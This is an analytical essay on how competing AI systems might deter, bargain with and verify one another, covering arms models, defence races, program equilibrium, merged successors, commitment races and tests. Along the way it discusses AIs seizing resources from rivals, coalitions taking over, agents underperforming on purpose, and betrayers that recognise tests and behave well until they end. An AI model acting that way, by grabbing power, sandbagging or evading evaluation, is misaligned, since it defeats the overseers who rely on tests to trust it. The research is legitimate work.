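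Under such a peace, the hostages remain in danger. An accident or a false alarm could still kill them, and a small yearly risk adds up. The reserves may also be expensive. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) warned that arms control of this kind could cost more than it saved. He also expected particular agreements to go out of date quickly. For example, a satellite that warns of an attack one year might help an attacker choose targets the next. But he thought enemies could cooperate on these measures without trusting each other, since both lose if striking first becomes attractive.

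Saved copies alone would be a poor reserve for an AI, because A would also need some way to harm B or rebuild its own position. B would have to know that the reserve exists without learning enough to destroy it. For example, A could perhaps show B that it has twenty protected sites without revealing where they are.

### How much force makes attack unprofitable

A reserve doesn't have to grow forever. In the draft paper *Arming and Arms Races*, Fearon (2011) points out that a standard repeated prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of an arms race because weapons accumulate and states can use them. In his model, two states decide in each period whether to build a unit of arms, and then whether to attack. The winner takes over the loser and gets 1 + β times its earlier income forever, where β is between 0 and 1. The loser gets nothing. A state therefore gains by eliminating the other, as it does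 when E is above R.

In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If conquest is worth arming for and the states are patient, each state builds until neither could win by secretly building one more unit, which happens when each has the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1).

| Advantage an attacker needs | Units at which both sides stop |
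|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

One extra unit gives a state exactly the required advantage of 1.5 to 1 when each side has two units (three against two), but not when each has three (four against three). The most dangerous time is before the states reach three units each. In this example, a state that fails to build in any of the first three periods is sure to face an attack or a demand backed by the threat of one.

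Fearon then makes the outcome of a war uncertain. A state does better by attacking than by keeping a stable peace if its chance of winning is above 1/(1 + β), which is about 56% when β is 0.8. Building enough weapons to make peace stable may now cost too much. In one of his examples, an extra unit of weapons gives a large advantage, and peace is stable only once each state has six units. If the states start with three or fewer, they prefer to fight at even odds rather than pay for the rest.

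He also considers a state that wants only security and faces one that wants conquest. Both arm at random, because if the first were certain to arm, the second would have no reason to, and the first could then save its money. If only the second arms, it attacks, but this is unlikely. In his numerical examples, by far the most likely result is peace, after the first state arms and the second gives up.

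For AI systems, the hard part may be how much one side can build in secret. In the model, one side can build one unit before the other can react. If B could add ten units in that time, and an attacker needed an advantage of 1.5 to 1, each side would need 21 units instead of three to deter an attack. Detecting the build-up earlier would lower that number.

### Defences that outpace attack

An agent that has just become powerful may not have time to build any reserve. Goldstein, whose bargaining models of war between humans and AIs came up earlier, examines this danger with a fellow philosopher. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence or several will end up shaping the future, which they call the polarity problem. In their basic model, the first very capable AI to appear tries to disable the second before the second can defend itself. It succeeds if

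attack time < lag + defence time

Attack time is how long the leader takes to prepare and carry out its attack. Defence time is how long the other AI takes to protect itself. The lag is how far the other AI is behind the leader.

Suppose B leads A by 60 days, needs six days to attack, and A needs three to defend itself. B can strike after six days, while A won't be protected until day 63. If the lead is 15 days and an attack takes 30, A is protected on day 18, with 12 days to spare. In the first case, A would gain almost nothing by cutting its defence time from three days to one. A would need B's lead to be shorter, or a defence prepared before A existed, such as software that finds and repairs security flaws automatically.

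Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that cyberattacks favour the attacker when both sides spend little. If the defender, A, and the attacker, B, each find one flaw in A's systems, they will probably find different ones, so B can still exploit its flaw after A has repaired the other. When both spend much more, A may find nearly all of the flaws and leave B with none to exploit.

The basic model assumes that the leader always attacks. In a later version, the leader weighs its chance of success against the consequences of failure. Suppose B leads, and victory is worth 100 to it while leaving A alone is worth 45. If a failed attack leaves B with 40, B should attack whenever its chance of success is above about 8%. If a failed attack leaves B with −100, it needs a chance above 72.5%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect attacks to be common unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation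 or the loss of trade.

A shield around A's reserve lowers B's chance of success, but a shield around B's own cities or data centres can make B more willing to strike first, because it limits how much A can retaliate after a failed attack.

An AI is also less likely to attack if it doesn't know whether it is the leader, because a hidden rival might be about to strike it. More rivals also make total victory harder. If B had an independent 90% chance of beating each of nine rivals, its chance of beating them all would be 39%.

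Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend increasing each AI's uncertainty about its rivals' capabilities. They recognise that this conflicts with the earlier finding that hidden strength can cause bargaining to fail. Their model leaves out bargaining because they doubt a leader could be trusted to keep a bargain. If agents can make deals that hold, secrecy may do more harm than good. The model also treats a completed defence as permanent. A real one would need repairs and upgrades, so A might have to win the same race many times.

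### Exposing a little at a time

Agents can sometimes avoid putting everything at risk at once. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first may find that the other doesn't pay. If they divide the money into small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution, and both can see that cheating would end a valuable series of exchanges. Small deals can also serve as practice for a larger one.

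Suppose A and B each have 100 units of equipment to trade with the other, and each unit is worth 1 to the agent giving it up and 1.5 to the one receiving it. A risks losing 100 units if both hand over everything at the same moment, but only one if they exchange one unit at a time.

But if both know which exchange is the last, neither has a reason to hand over the final unit. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the textbook conclusion: "When there is no future, the only rational move is to defect." Since both expect a betrayal in exchange 100, neither gains by cooperating in exchange 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier exchange, back to the first.

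The agents can avoid this if they don't know when the series will end. For each exchange, T is 1.5, R is 0.5 and P is 0, so the threat of permanent retaliation can deter betrayal only if δ is at least two-thirds. A two-thirds chance of another exchange is enough if the agents don't otherwise discount the future.

A small outside penalty also helps. If any agent that cheats would lose reputation worth two units, withholding the last unit to save one isn't worthwhile, so cooperation doesn't unravel from the end. The same penalty would be far too small to deter cheating in a single exchange of 100 units.

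Schelling recommended dividing punishments as well. A government may not believe a donor's threat to end all aid over any misuse, because ending the aid would hurt them both. A threat to make a small cut for each small misuse is more credible. A small cut also does less harm if the donor has made a mistake, whereas permanent retaliation would end the relationship over one misunderstanding.

However, a betrayer can divide its actions too. If A has threatened to respond only to a major attack, B can take one small thing after another without giving A a clear occasion to respond. Some things can't be split up, such as a password that gives control of a whole data centre. Small exchanges also protect only what is being exchanged, so B can deal honestly over each unit of equipment and still attack everything else A owns.

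### Punishment by third parties

If B can eliminate A, others may still be able to punish B. *Defect or Cooperate*, a 2018 post on LessWrong, imagines ten AIs of roughly equal power that each control a tenth of the available computers. One of them wants only paperclips. It can cooperate and keep its tenth, or it can try to seize everything and lose its own share if the others stop it.

If everything is worth 1, trying to seize it is worth F, the chance that the attempt succeeds. Cooperating is worth 0.1 × G, where G is the chance that no other AI succeeds in seizing everything. The post assumes that the group is equally good at stopping any of its members, so G is 1 − F.

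| Chance that the group stops a betrayer | Cooperating | Seizing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

With ten equal AIs, betraying and cooperating are equally good for each AI when the group stops about 91% of betrayal attempts. A hundred equal AIs would have to stop about 99%, because each has a smaller share to lose. Caution lowers the required rate, so if the ten AIs value resources at their square root, stopping 76% is enough.

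The example depends heavily on the AIs having equal power. An AI that secretly improves itself until it has a 30% chance of beating the others will no longer be satisfied with a tenth of everything. The danger comes when an AI's chance of winning exceeds its share, so a large AI isn't necessarily a threat. If it already has 40% under the agreement, a 30% chance of winning everything isn't worth taking.

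The calculation also considers only one possible betrayer at a time. If all nine of the other AIs try, each with a 9% chance of success, the chance that none succeeds falls from 91% to about 43%. Cooperating is then worth about 0.043, before counting damage from the fighting, though a survivor might also inherit some of the losers' shares. In this case, an AI should cooperate if it expects the others to do so, and attack first if it expects them to attack.

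Coalitions are a more serious problem. Suppose six of the ten AIs join forces and have an 80% chance of defeating the other four. Each would expect 0.8/6, or about 0.13, which is more than the 0.099 it gets from cooperating with an excellent police force. They might still hold back, because four of the six could then turn on the other two. An AI that can't be sure of being among the last four may prefer the original agreement.

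The group must also be willing to fight. Each member would like the others to take the losses from stopping B, and B can offer some members a share of A's resources if they don't fight.

One commenter on the post doubted that anyone could arrange for AIs to police each other, and wanted a clearer account of how to kill an AI. Another said that a similar balance mostly works for humans, since nobody has taken over much of the world for very long, but suspected that this is due less to the balance than to people's short lives, physical fragility and limited use for more power. An AI may have none of these limits.

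According to the post, cooperation would last only until the AIs can leave Earth, because they could then head for different stars, out of one another's reach. This is the last-step problem on a much larger scale, since an AI that nobody can catch no longer has to fear the group.

### Making failed bargains less destructive

Even agents that don't want to betray each other may fight because they make incompatible demands. In the following game, called Chicken, A and B each either insist on a large share or yield. If both insist, they fight.

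If they agree to make a fight less destructive, both have more reason to insist. The second column of payoffs below shows what happens if they reduce the damage from −9 to −2 and change nothing else. The third shows a reform proposed in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026).

| | Original game | Only the fight changes | Every outcome changes |
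|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| A insists, B yields | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A yields, B insists | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Insisting pays if the other insists with a chance below | 17% | 40% | 17% |
| Expected payoff to each if both choose at random in equilibrium | 2.7 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

When only the payoffs from a fight change, the agents insist more often and both are worse off on average. In the third column, every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so each agent has the same reasons to insist or yield as before. If they play as they would have in the original game, neither can be worse off, whatever the outcome.

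This is a *safe Pareto improvement*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off, and this one is safe because nobody has to predict how the original game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for people who leave a negotiation to representatives. These people can agree to change which options their representatives consider and how their representatives value the results. An ordinary compromise is harder to reach, because if A and B each expect the other to yield, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who gets the larger share.

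The better payoffs in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example come from a concession B can make that gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this without an agreement, because yielding is always better for it. But the two can agree to use the concession and divide the 8 with a payment. The agents still choose whether to "insist" or "yield", but these choices are now only signals that determine what the agreement requires. If A insists and B yields, B makes the concession and A pays it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both insist, a lottery starts a real fight about 42% of the time and otherwise has both yield.

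The danger of a total loss therefore remains. If a fight were worth −10,000 to each side, the same rule would still start a fight about half the time when both sides insisted. The method also requires value that one side can transfer to the other, and not every game can be improved this way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine actions per side, and found that allowing payments made these improvements much more common.

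They also suggest bringing in an outside investor. A and B could agree that, instead of fighting, they will cooperate and give the investor everything the fight would have destroyed. This leaves A and B as badly off as if they had fought, so they have the same reason to avoid that outcome, but nothing is destroyed. The investor pays them for this right beforehand, and they keep the money whatever happens.

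Usually more than one such improvement is possible, and A and B may prefer different ones. They then have to bargain over which to use. Payments make improvements more common, but they also make this second bargain harder, because the sides can divide the gains in many ways. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) takes a related approach called "renegotiation". Each side's program bargains as it normally would, and if the result is wasteful, the programs replace it with one that is better for both sides.

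A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a case in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves a local market. Bob could make his AI agent care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her buying the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She is as likely to get her way as before, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

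The agent has to treat the two threats alike. If it takes the harmless threat less seriously, Alice will go back to the harmful one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested language models in 101 scenarios, each with a harmful threat and an equally costly harmless one. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than training it to do so. A three-step procedure worked about as well as training. The model first checked for a harmless threat, then rewrote it as the harmful version, and answered that version in a separate conversation that didn't mention the surrogate goal. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

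All of the training used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so newer models may follow the simple instruction better. But good behaviour in a test only helps Bob if Alice believes that his agent really cares about the burned money. Otherwise, she has no reason to change her threat.

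## Making a promise binding

Alice will switch to the harmless threat only if she believes that Bob's agent cares about the burned money. Any promise between A and B raises the same difficulty, because each needs a good reason to expect the other to keep its word even when it would gain by breaking it. Game theorists call a promise or threat a *credible commitment* when others have good reason to believe it will be carried out. People make commitments credible with contracts, deposits and reputations, but contracts need a court, deposits need a trustee, and reputations need future partners. AI systems might manage without these by reading each other's code, relying on how similarly they reason, or rebuilding themselves. This section assumes for now that B runs the code it displays, which is a separate problem.

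### Programs that read each other's code

Suppose A and B will play a prisoner's dilemma once, and each submits a program to choose its move. Each program receives the other's code before choosing. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a *program equilibrium* as an outcome in which neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

His simplest program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and betrays otherwise. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, agents A and B get 3 each if both submit it. If B submits anything else, A's program betrays B's, and B gets at most 1. B therefore has no reason to switch, even though the two play only once and nobody can punish B afterwards.

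Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any outcome in which each player gets at least as much as the others could limit it to by punishing it. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview by Filan (2026), the computer scientist Oesterheld gives a lopsided example. Each player can either take $1 or give the other player $3. In one equilibrium, A always gives and B gives only 60% of the time, so A expects $1.80 and B expects $3.40. A accepts this because B's program would otherwise never give, which would leave A with $1. Programs can therefore enforce a bargain without determining which one the players choose.

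Matching code is also brittle, since an extra space in one program is enough to make both betray. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Looser checks on the text can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code, and he thinks the winner contained those words but betrayed anyway.

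### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would respond to what B's program does rather than how its code is written. The obvious method is to run B's program and copy its choice. But if B's program does the same, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the loop with a program called FairBot, which instead searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and betrays otherwise. Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, although mutual betrayal might also seem consistent with their rules. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem.

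The theorem is about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. A system strong enough for arithmetic can't generally prove that whatever it proves is true. Löb showed that if it can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" for some particular statement, it can also prove the statement itself. For two FairBots, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate", and suppose for the moment that it has a proof.
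2. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, and its own rule would make it cooperate too. The statement would therefore be true.
3. This reasoning uses only the two programs' code, so the formal system can carry it out. The system can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove the statement with no "if". Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

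The result depends on what the programs try to prove. If each program instead searched for a proof that the other would betray it, and betrayed the other when it found one, both would betray by the same argument.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that betrays it, as long as its formal system proves only true statements, so it suits an agent that fears a total loss. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and even with some that use different formal systems. A real program can't search through proofs forever, but two FairBots still cooperate if each checks every proof up to a large enough length. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since used a computer to check this kind of cooperation.

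FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get more by betraying it. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would betray a program that always betrays. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but betrays programs that always cooperate. The restraint of the AI described earlier, which never arms whatever the threat, would therefore calm frightened agents but give PrudentBot a reason to attack.

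Oesterheld is less sure that exploiting such programs is wise. B might have chosen its program at random from a list that includes an unconditional cooperator and a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. A's program then can't tell whether it is playing against the unconditional cooperator or being tested by the second program.

The bigger difficulty is finding the proofs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that proving anything about a large neural network's output may be difficult or impossible. Two advanced AIs that use FairBot's rule could therefore both be willing to cooperate and still betray each other because neither can find a proof. Oesterheld and Filan treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about another agent, but nobody has shown that Löb's theorem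 applies to such beliefs.

### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to the idea of running the other program and found a simple way to stop the loop. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would play against it, then copies the result.

If A and B both submit this program, A's will probably run B's, which will probably run A's again. But each run has a chance ε of stopping the chain. When ε is 1%, the average chain is about 100 runs long, and the chance that it is still going after 500 runs is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that choice, and so on back to the start. Both agents therefore cooperate, however long the chain is.

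The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. B could try to exploit the chance ε that A cooperates without looking. With the payoffs from the first prisoner's dilemma (T = 90, R = 50, P = 30), a program that always betrays would earn B 90ε + 30(1 − ε), or 30 + 60ε. This is no more than the 50 from cooperation as long as ε is at most one-third. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of two-thirds for payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

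A has a stricter limit to consider if betrayal would mean a total loss. Against a certain betrayer, A's program still cooperates with probability ε, so A's expected payoff is

εS + (1 − ε)P

The table uses R = 50, P = 30 and S = −10,000. In the last column, there is a 1% chance that B's program always betrays, and otherwise it is the same as A's.

| ε | Average runs before the chain stops | Payoff against a certain betrayer | Payoff with a 1% chance of facing one |
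|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | −973 | 39.8 |
| 1% | 100 | −70.3 | 48.8 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 29.0 | 49.8 |

Under the same 1% risk, simply trusting B was worth −50.5 to A, so A had to refuse the agreement. With the program, the agreement is worth almost as much as certain cooperation, because A suffers a total loss only if B is a betrayer and A's program also happens to cooperate without looking.

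A smaller ε is safer but slower. With ε at 0.01% and ten seconds per run, an average chain would take more than a day. Oesterheld suggests that when both sides use his program, A's program could pick the length of the chain at random and skip the runs, since nothing happens until the chain stops.

The program gives much less protection against unpredictable betrayal. Suppose B's program has a fault that makes it betray at random 1% of the time. A's simulation will usually show B cooperating, but the real decision is a separate random draw. B therefore betrays a cooperating A about 0.99% of the time, and A's expected payoff is about −49, hardly better than if it had trusted B without a simulation. A could run B's program 10,000 times to find the fault, but this works only if B's program doesn't simulate A's in the same way and can't distinguish a simulation from the real decision.

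With three players, the chains may never end. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each run starts almost two more on average. When ε is 1%, there are about 926 runs at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. If the first number is below ε, a program acts immediately. Otherwise it simulates the others but removes numbers from the front of the sequence it passes to them, so each simulated program is closer to stopping.

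These programs can support nearly every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem if they share random numbers, but programs that rely on simulation can't always do this if each draws its own. Suppose A and B must act together to punish a third agent, C, which betrays the others with a small probability. C may betray in A's simulation but cooperate in B's, so A punishes C without B.

Agents don't all need to choose the same method. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that his program cooperates with FairBot, and with a version of PrudentBot that allows for the small chance ε. The program that checks for an exact copy of itself doesn't cooperate with any of them. A and B could therefore design their programs separately, as long as both programs check the other's behaviour instead of its text.

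### Relying on similar reasoning

If A and B are copies of the same AI, A may not need to inspect B. Barasz and colleagues trace this argument to Rapoport in the 1960s. Two rational players in the same position should make the same choice, just as two good students who work out the same sum will get the same answer. If only mutual cooperation and mutual betrayal are possible, each should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning *superrationality*.

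Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability r, whichever choice A makes. If A cooperates, it can expect rR + (1 − r)S. If A betrays, it can expect rP + (1 − r)T. Cooperating is better when

r > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P))

| T, R, P | S | Chance of a match needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0 | 71% |
| 5, 3, 1 | −100 | 98% |
| 90, 50, 30 | −10,000 | 99.8% |

When betrayal would mean a total loss, even copies may not be similar enough. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. If B would betray in 1% of the cases where A cooperates, r is at most 99%, and A should not rely on similarity.

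Decision theorists disagree about whether A should reason this way. According to *causal decision theory*, A should consider only what its choice causes. A's choice has no effect on B's, and whatever B does, A gets more by betraying, so A should betray. According to *evidential decision theory*, the argument from similarity is sound, because A's cooperation would be good evidence that B is cooperating too.

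*Functional decision theory* accepts the argument in fewer cases. It treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. If B runs the same procedure as A, A should choose as though it were choosing for both of them. If their past choices merely happened to match, A's decision doesn't determine B's, and A should betray.

Program equilibrium avoids a dispute over whether an agent should cooperate with its copy. A defender of causal decision theory can point out that an agent that cooperates with its copy gets 3 when it could have had 5 by betraying it. Critics reply that two copies that reason this way both betray and get 1 each. In program equilibrium, A's program affects what B's program does because B's program reads it, so an agent that accepts causal decision theory can also have good reason to submit FairBot.

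Even if A and B run identical code, they may have different instructions, memories and owners, and one may be in a much stronger position. If A thinks "B will cooperate because it reasons as I do, so I can safely betray it", a true copy will think the same, and both will betray. A can rely on their similarity only if its own choice, including its response to this temptation, is still good evidence about B's.

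Similarity made cooperation harder in the arms race model, where agents with nearly the same cost of arming each treated the other's choice as fixed. An agent that accepts the argument from similarity would instead consider what happens if both follow the same rule, and might stay unarmed. So A needs to know both how much B resembles A and which decision theory B follows.

### Changing what an agent wants

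B could also make its promise credible by changing its goals so that it no longer wants to betray A. Suppose B comes to count each unit A gains or loses as k units of its own. If A cooperates, B then gets 50 + 50k by cooperating and 90 − 10,000k by betraying. Cooperating is better for B when k is above about 0.004.

B needs to care only slightly about A because A would lose so much if betrayed. If a betrayed A got 0 instead of −10,000, k would have to be above 80%. Caring about A also wouldn't make B an easy victim, because B would still do better to protect itself if A betrayed it. The change therefore turns B's side of the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

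Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an AGI might change its goals for this kind of reason. The change would influence others only if they could at least partly observe those goals. Changing its goals could also make an AGI's threats more credible. If B made itself enjoy A's losses, for example, A would have more reason to believe B's threat to start a war that would hurt them both.

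A and B could go further and replace themselves with a joint successor, as someone proposed in the LessWrong thread. Wei Dai argued in a 2019 post on the same forum that AIs may be able to coordinate much more easily than people because they could merge in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences could reach agreements with each other, and such agents might redesign themselves to make their minds easier to read.

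A merger would also solve the problem of shifting power. B can't use its new data centre against A if both agents have handed everything to a successor that has no interest in either side winning.

But the successor's goals would need careful design. Suppose A and B have 100 units of resources to divide, each values resources linearly, and they build a successor to maximise 0.6 times A's value plus 0.4 times B's. The successor would give all 100 units to A's goal, because each unit counts for more there. If the value each agent placed on resources grew with the square root of the amount, the same weights would give A about 69 units and B about 31. Agents with linear values would therefore do better to agree on fixed shares or a lottery than on weights.

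### Why a successor may be hard to trust

A merger requires goals that A and B can find, copy and combine. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, explains why an AI made by machine learning may not have access to its own goals in this form. Developers write an *objective function*, which scores the system's behaviour during training. The system may instead learn to pursue something that was only correlated with a high score.

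Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, which required collecting keys. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers later put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, although half were useless.

A and B could easily combine their objective functions and produce a successor that neither of them wants. In Salib's example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips, and it learns to value bending metal. If it trains a more capable successor with the same objective function, the successor may discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and learn to value casting instead. That would be a failure by the original AI's values. The original AI can't copy its goal directly into the successor, because learned goals are spread across billions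 of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

An exact copy avoids retraining but may still be a rival. If A wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, its copy will want the same for itself and compete with A for metal. Salib thinks such self-centred goals are likely because training usually rewards a system for what it does rather than for what others achieve.

Salib concludes that an AI able to improve itself would probably refuse to do so until it had learned how to give a successor the right goals. An AI that can't trust a successor it builds for itself has even less reason to trust one it builds with a rival. But Salib thinks AIs might cooperate to prevent self-improvement by showing each other their code, though he acknowledges that this depends on whether they can understand it. An AI that can't understand its own goals well enough to copy them may not understand a rival's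 code well enough to trust the rival either.

A may still agree to a merger, because it only needs the successor to be better than its other options. Suppose war is worth 50 to A, a successor that works as planned is worth 60, and a faulty one is worth 0. A should agree to the merger if the chance of a fault is below 10/60, or about 17%. If a faulty successor would instead be a total loss, worth −10,000, the chance of a fault would have to be below about 0.1%.

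The handover is also dangerous. If A transfers its power plants first, B can keep its own and seize the successor. They could transfer resources in small steps, as in the earlier exchange of equipment, but some step may give whoever controls the successor enough power to take the rest. B might also have hidden a flaw in the successor's design that would later give B control.

Still, a merger concentrates the danger in a short period. A handover with a single 1% risk would be much safer than a promise with a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 periods, if the successor stays reliable afterwards. A and B could reduce the risk further by giving the successor only the disputed resource and keeping enough to defend themselves, but then they could still fight each other.

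### Racing to commit first

Agents that can make binding promises can also make binding demands. In the earlier bargaining example, war was worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both preferred any split that gave A between 50 and 70. If B can see that A has irrevocably bound itself to fight unless it gets 69, B does best to accept 31. If B binds itself first, it can demand 49 and leave A with 51. Each side therefore wants to commit first, which creates a *commitment race*.

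In such a race, thinking carefully first can be a disadvantage. If A studies B's code before deciding what to demand, it may find that B has already committed to 49, and a sensible A will give in. B can predict this, so it has a reason to commit without looking at A's code, and A has the same reason to commit blindly. If both do so, their demands add up to 118 out of 100, and they fight.

The prospect of ruin has mixed effects on this race. In the game of Chicken described earlier, insisting was worthwhile if the chance that the other side would insist was below 17%. If a clash cost each side 10,000 instead of 9, that limit would fall to about 0.02%, so an agent that isn't sure it is first should be very reluctant to commit. But if it can show that it is first, the other side has even more reason to yield, which makes being first a more certain advantage.

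Conditional commitments can prevent some of these clashes. A could demand 69 but add that it will accept 60 if B has also committed to an incompatible demand. If B demands 49 and likewise adds that it will accept 40, the two settle on 60 and 40. But B may think an even split is fairer and refuse to accept less than 50. The fallback demands then add up to 110, and each side has a reason to commit to its fallback before the other does, just as it did with its opening demand.

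B could also take advantage of a flexible A by committing to 49 with no conditions. A could discourage this by sometimes refusing, even though accepting would be better for A by then. Suppose A considers 60 for itself and 40 for B fair. If A accepts B's demand for 49 only half the time and otherwise fights, B expects 0.5 × 49 + 0.5 × 30 = 39.5, slightly less than the 40 it would have got by accepting the fair split. If a fight were worth −10,000 to B instead of 30, A would need to refuse only about 0.09% of the time. But this deters B only if B reads A's policy before making its own commitment. A must also be willing to risk ruin over 9 units.

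Promises of the form "I will if you will" can also be circular, as FairBot's rule seemed to be. Each commitment can avoid this by naming the exact commitments it will accept. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* points out that this excludes other commitments that would produce the same behavior, which is also the weakness of matching code. The paper extends Oesterheld's simulation method to more than two players and to agents with private information. An agent's program can then base both its actions and what it discloses on the other programs.

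This could help with the hidden advantage discussed at the start, which A would lose by revealing it. A's program could disclose the advantage only to a program that would use the information to agree on a split. The designers would still have to decide what split the advantage justifies.

### How these commitments fail

An agent that fears a total loss and can't get a perfect commitment should prefer one that fails by making both sides betray. A FairBot that can't find a proof loses the gains from cooperation but isn't exposed to betrayal. A program that relies on similarity or on a successor's goals can fail while A is still cooperating, and A may find out too late to respond. Looking for warning signs while the stakes are small is especially useful in those cases.

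| Method | How it can fail | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Matching code | A harmless difference makes both sides betray | Cooperation stops after one side makes a trivial edit |
| Proof | Neither side finds a proof, or the formal system proves something false | The search reaches its limit without a result, or a program breaks a "proven" promise in a trial |
| Simulation | B acts at random, or can tell that A is simulating it | Repeated simulations disagree with one another or with B's real choices |
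| Similar reasoning | A difference in role, memory or chance leads to a different choice | Copies choose differently in trial games, especially after swapping roles |
| Changed goals | Later training or new abilities change them again | B starts accepting small gains that cost A a great deal |
| Joint successor | It favours one side, or pursues something neither wanted | It departs from the agreed shares when it controls only a small part of the resources |
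| Early commitment | The two sides make incompatible demands | Each announces a demand before learning about the other and won't say what would change it |

Trials are less informative about a successor than about a program that makes one fixed decision. A successor may divide ten power plants as agreed in a trial and then develop different goals as it becomes more capable, or it may wait to break the agreement until A and B can no longer take the plants back.

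## Checking whether the other agent will keep its word

A program can bind B only if B runs the program it shows A. A may also want to know what B could do to A, what B has already done and what B wants. *Verification* means gathering evidence about these things other than B's own word.

### What A can check

| What A checks | A possible check | What a good result can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Count B's chips and test what B can do | B has other chips, or does badly on purpose |
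| Actions | Read records that B can't secretly alter | B acts where nothing keeps a record |
| Running code | Have B's chips report which program they run | B runs a different program on other chips |
| Intentions | Put B in tempting situations, or study its internal workings | B recognises the test, or changes its goals later |

Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* describes several such checks. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and a well-designed system can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. A mathematical proof can sometimes show whether code written by a model matches the model's description of it. Cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's parameters.

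A doesn't need a good answer in every row. If B has no way to harm A, A can ignore B's intentions, which are usually the hardest to check. But if B could build a weapon in a week, A would have to check B's capabilities again within that week.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B will betray it, and has a test that catches 90% of betrayers and never flags an innocent agent. Out of 1,000 agents like B, 50 are betrayers. The test catches 45 of them, so 5 betrayers pass along with the 950 innocent agents. If B passes, the chance that it will betray A falls to 5/955, or about 0.5%.

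This calculation uses *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the chance of betrayal before the test and c is the share of betrayers the test catches, the chance after a pass is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

A second, independent pass reduces the chance of betrayal to about 0.05%. If A's break-even probability is 1%, A should guard before the test and rely on B after a single pass.

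But a second test helps this much only if it can catch betrayers that passed the first. Suppose half of all betrayers recognise every such test and behave well until it is over. The test still catches 90% of the other half.

| Tests passed | Every betrayer has a 90% chance of failing each test | Half of betrayers pass every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 2.6% |
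| 10 | Almost 0 | 2.6% |

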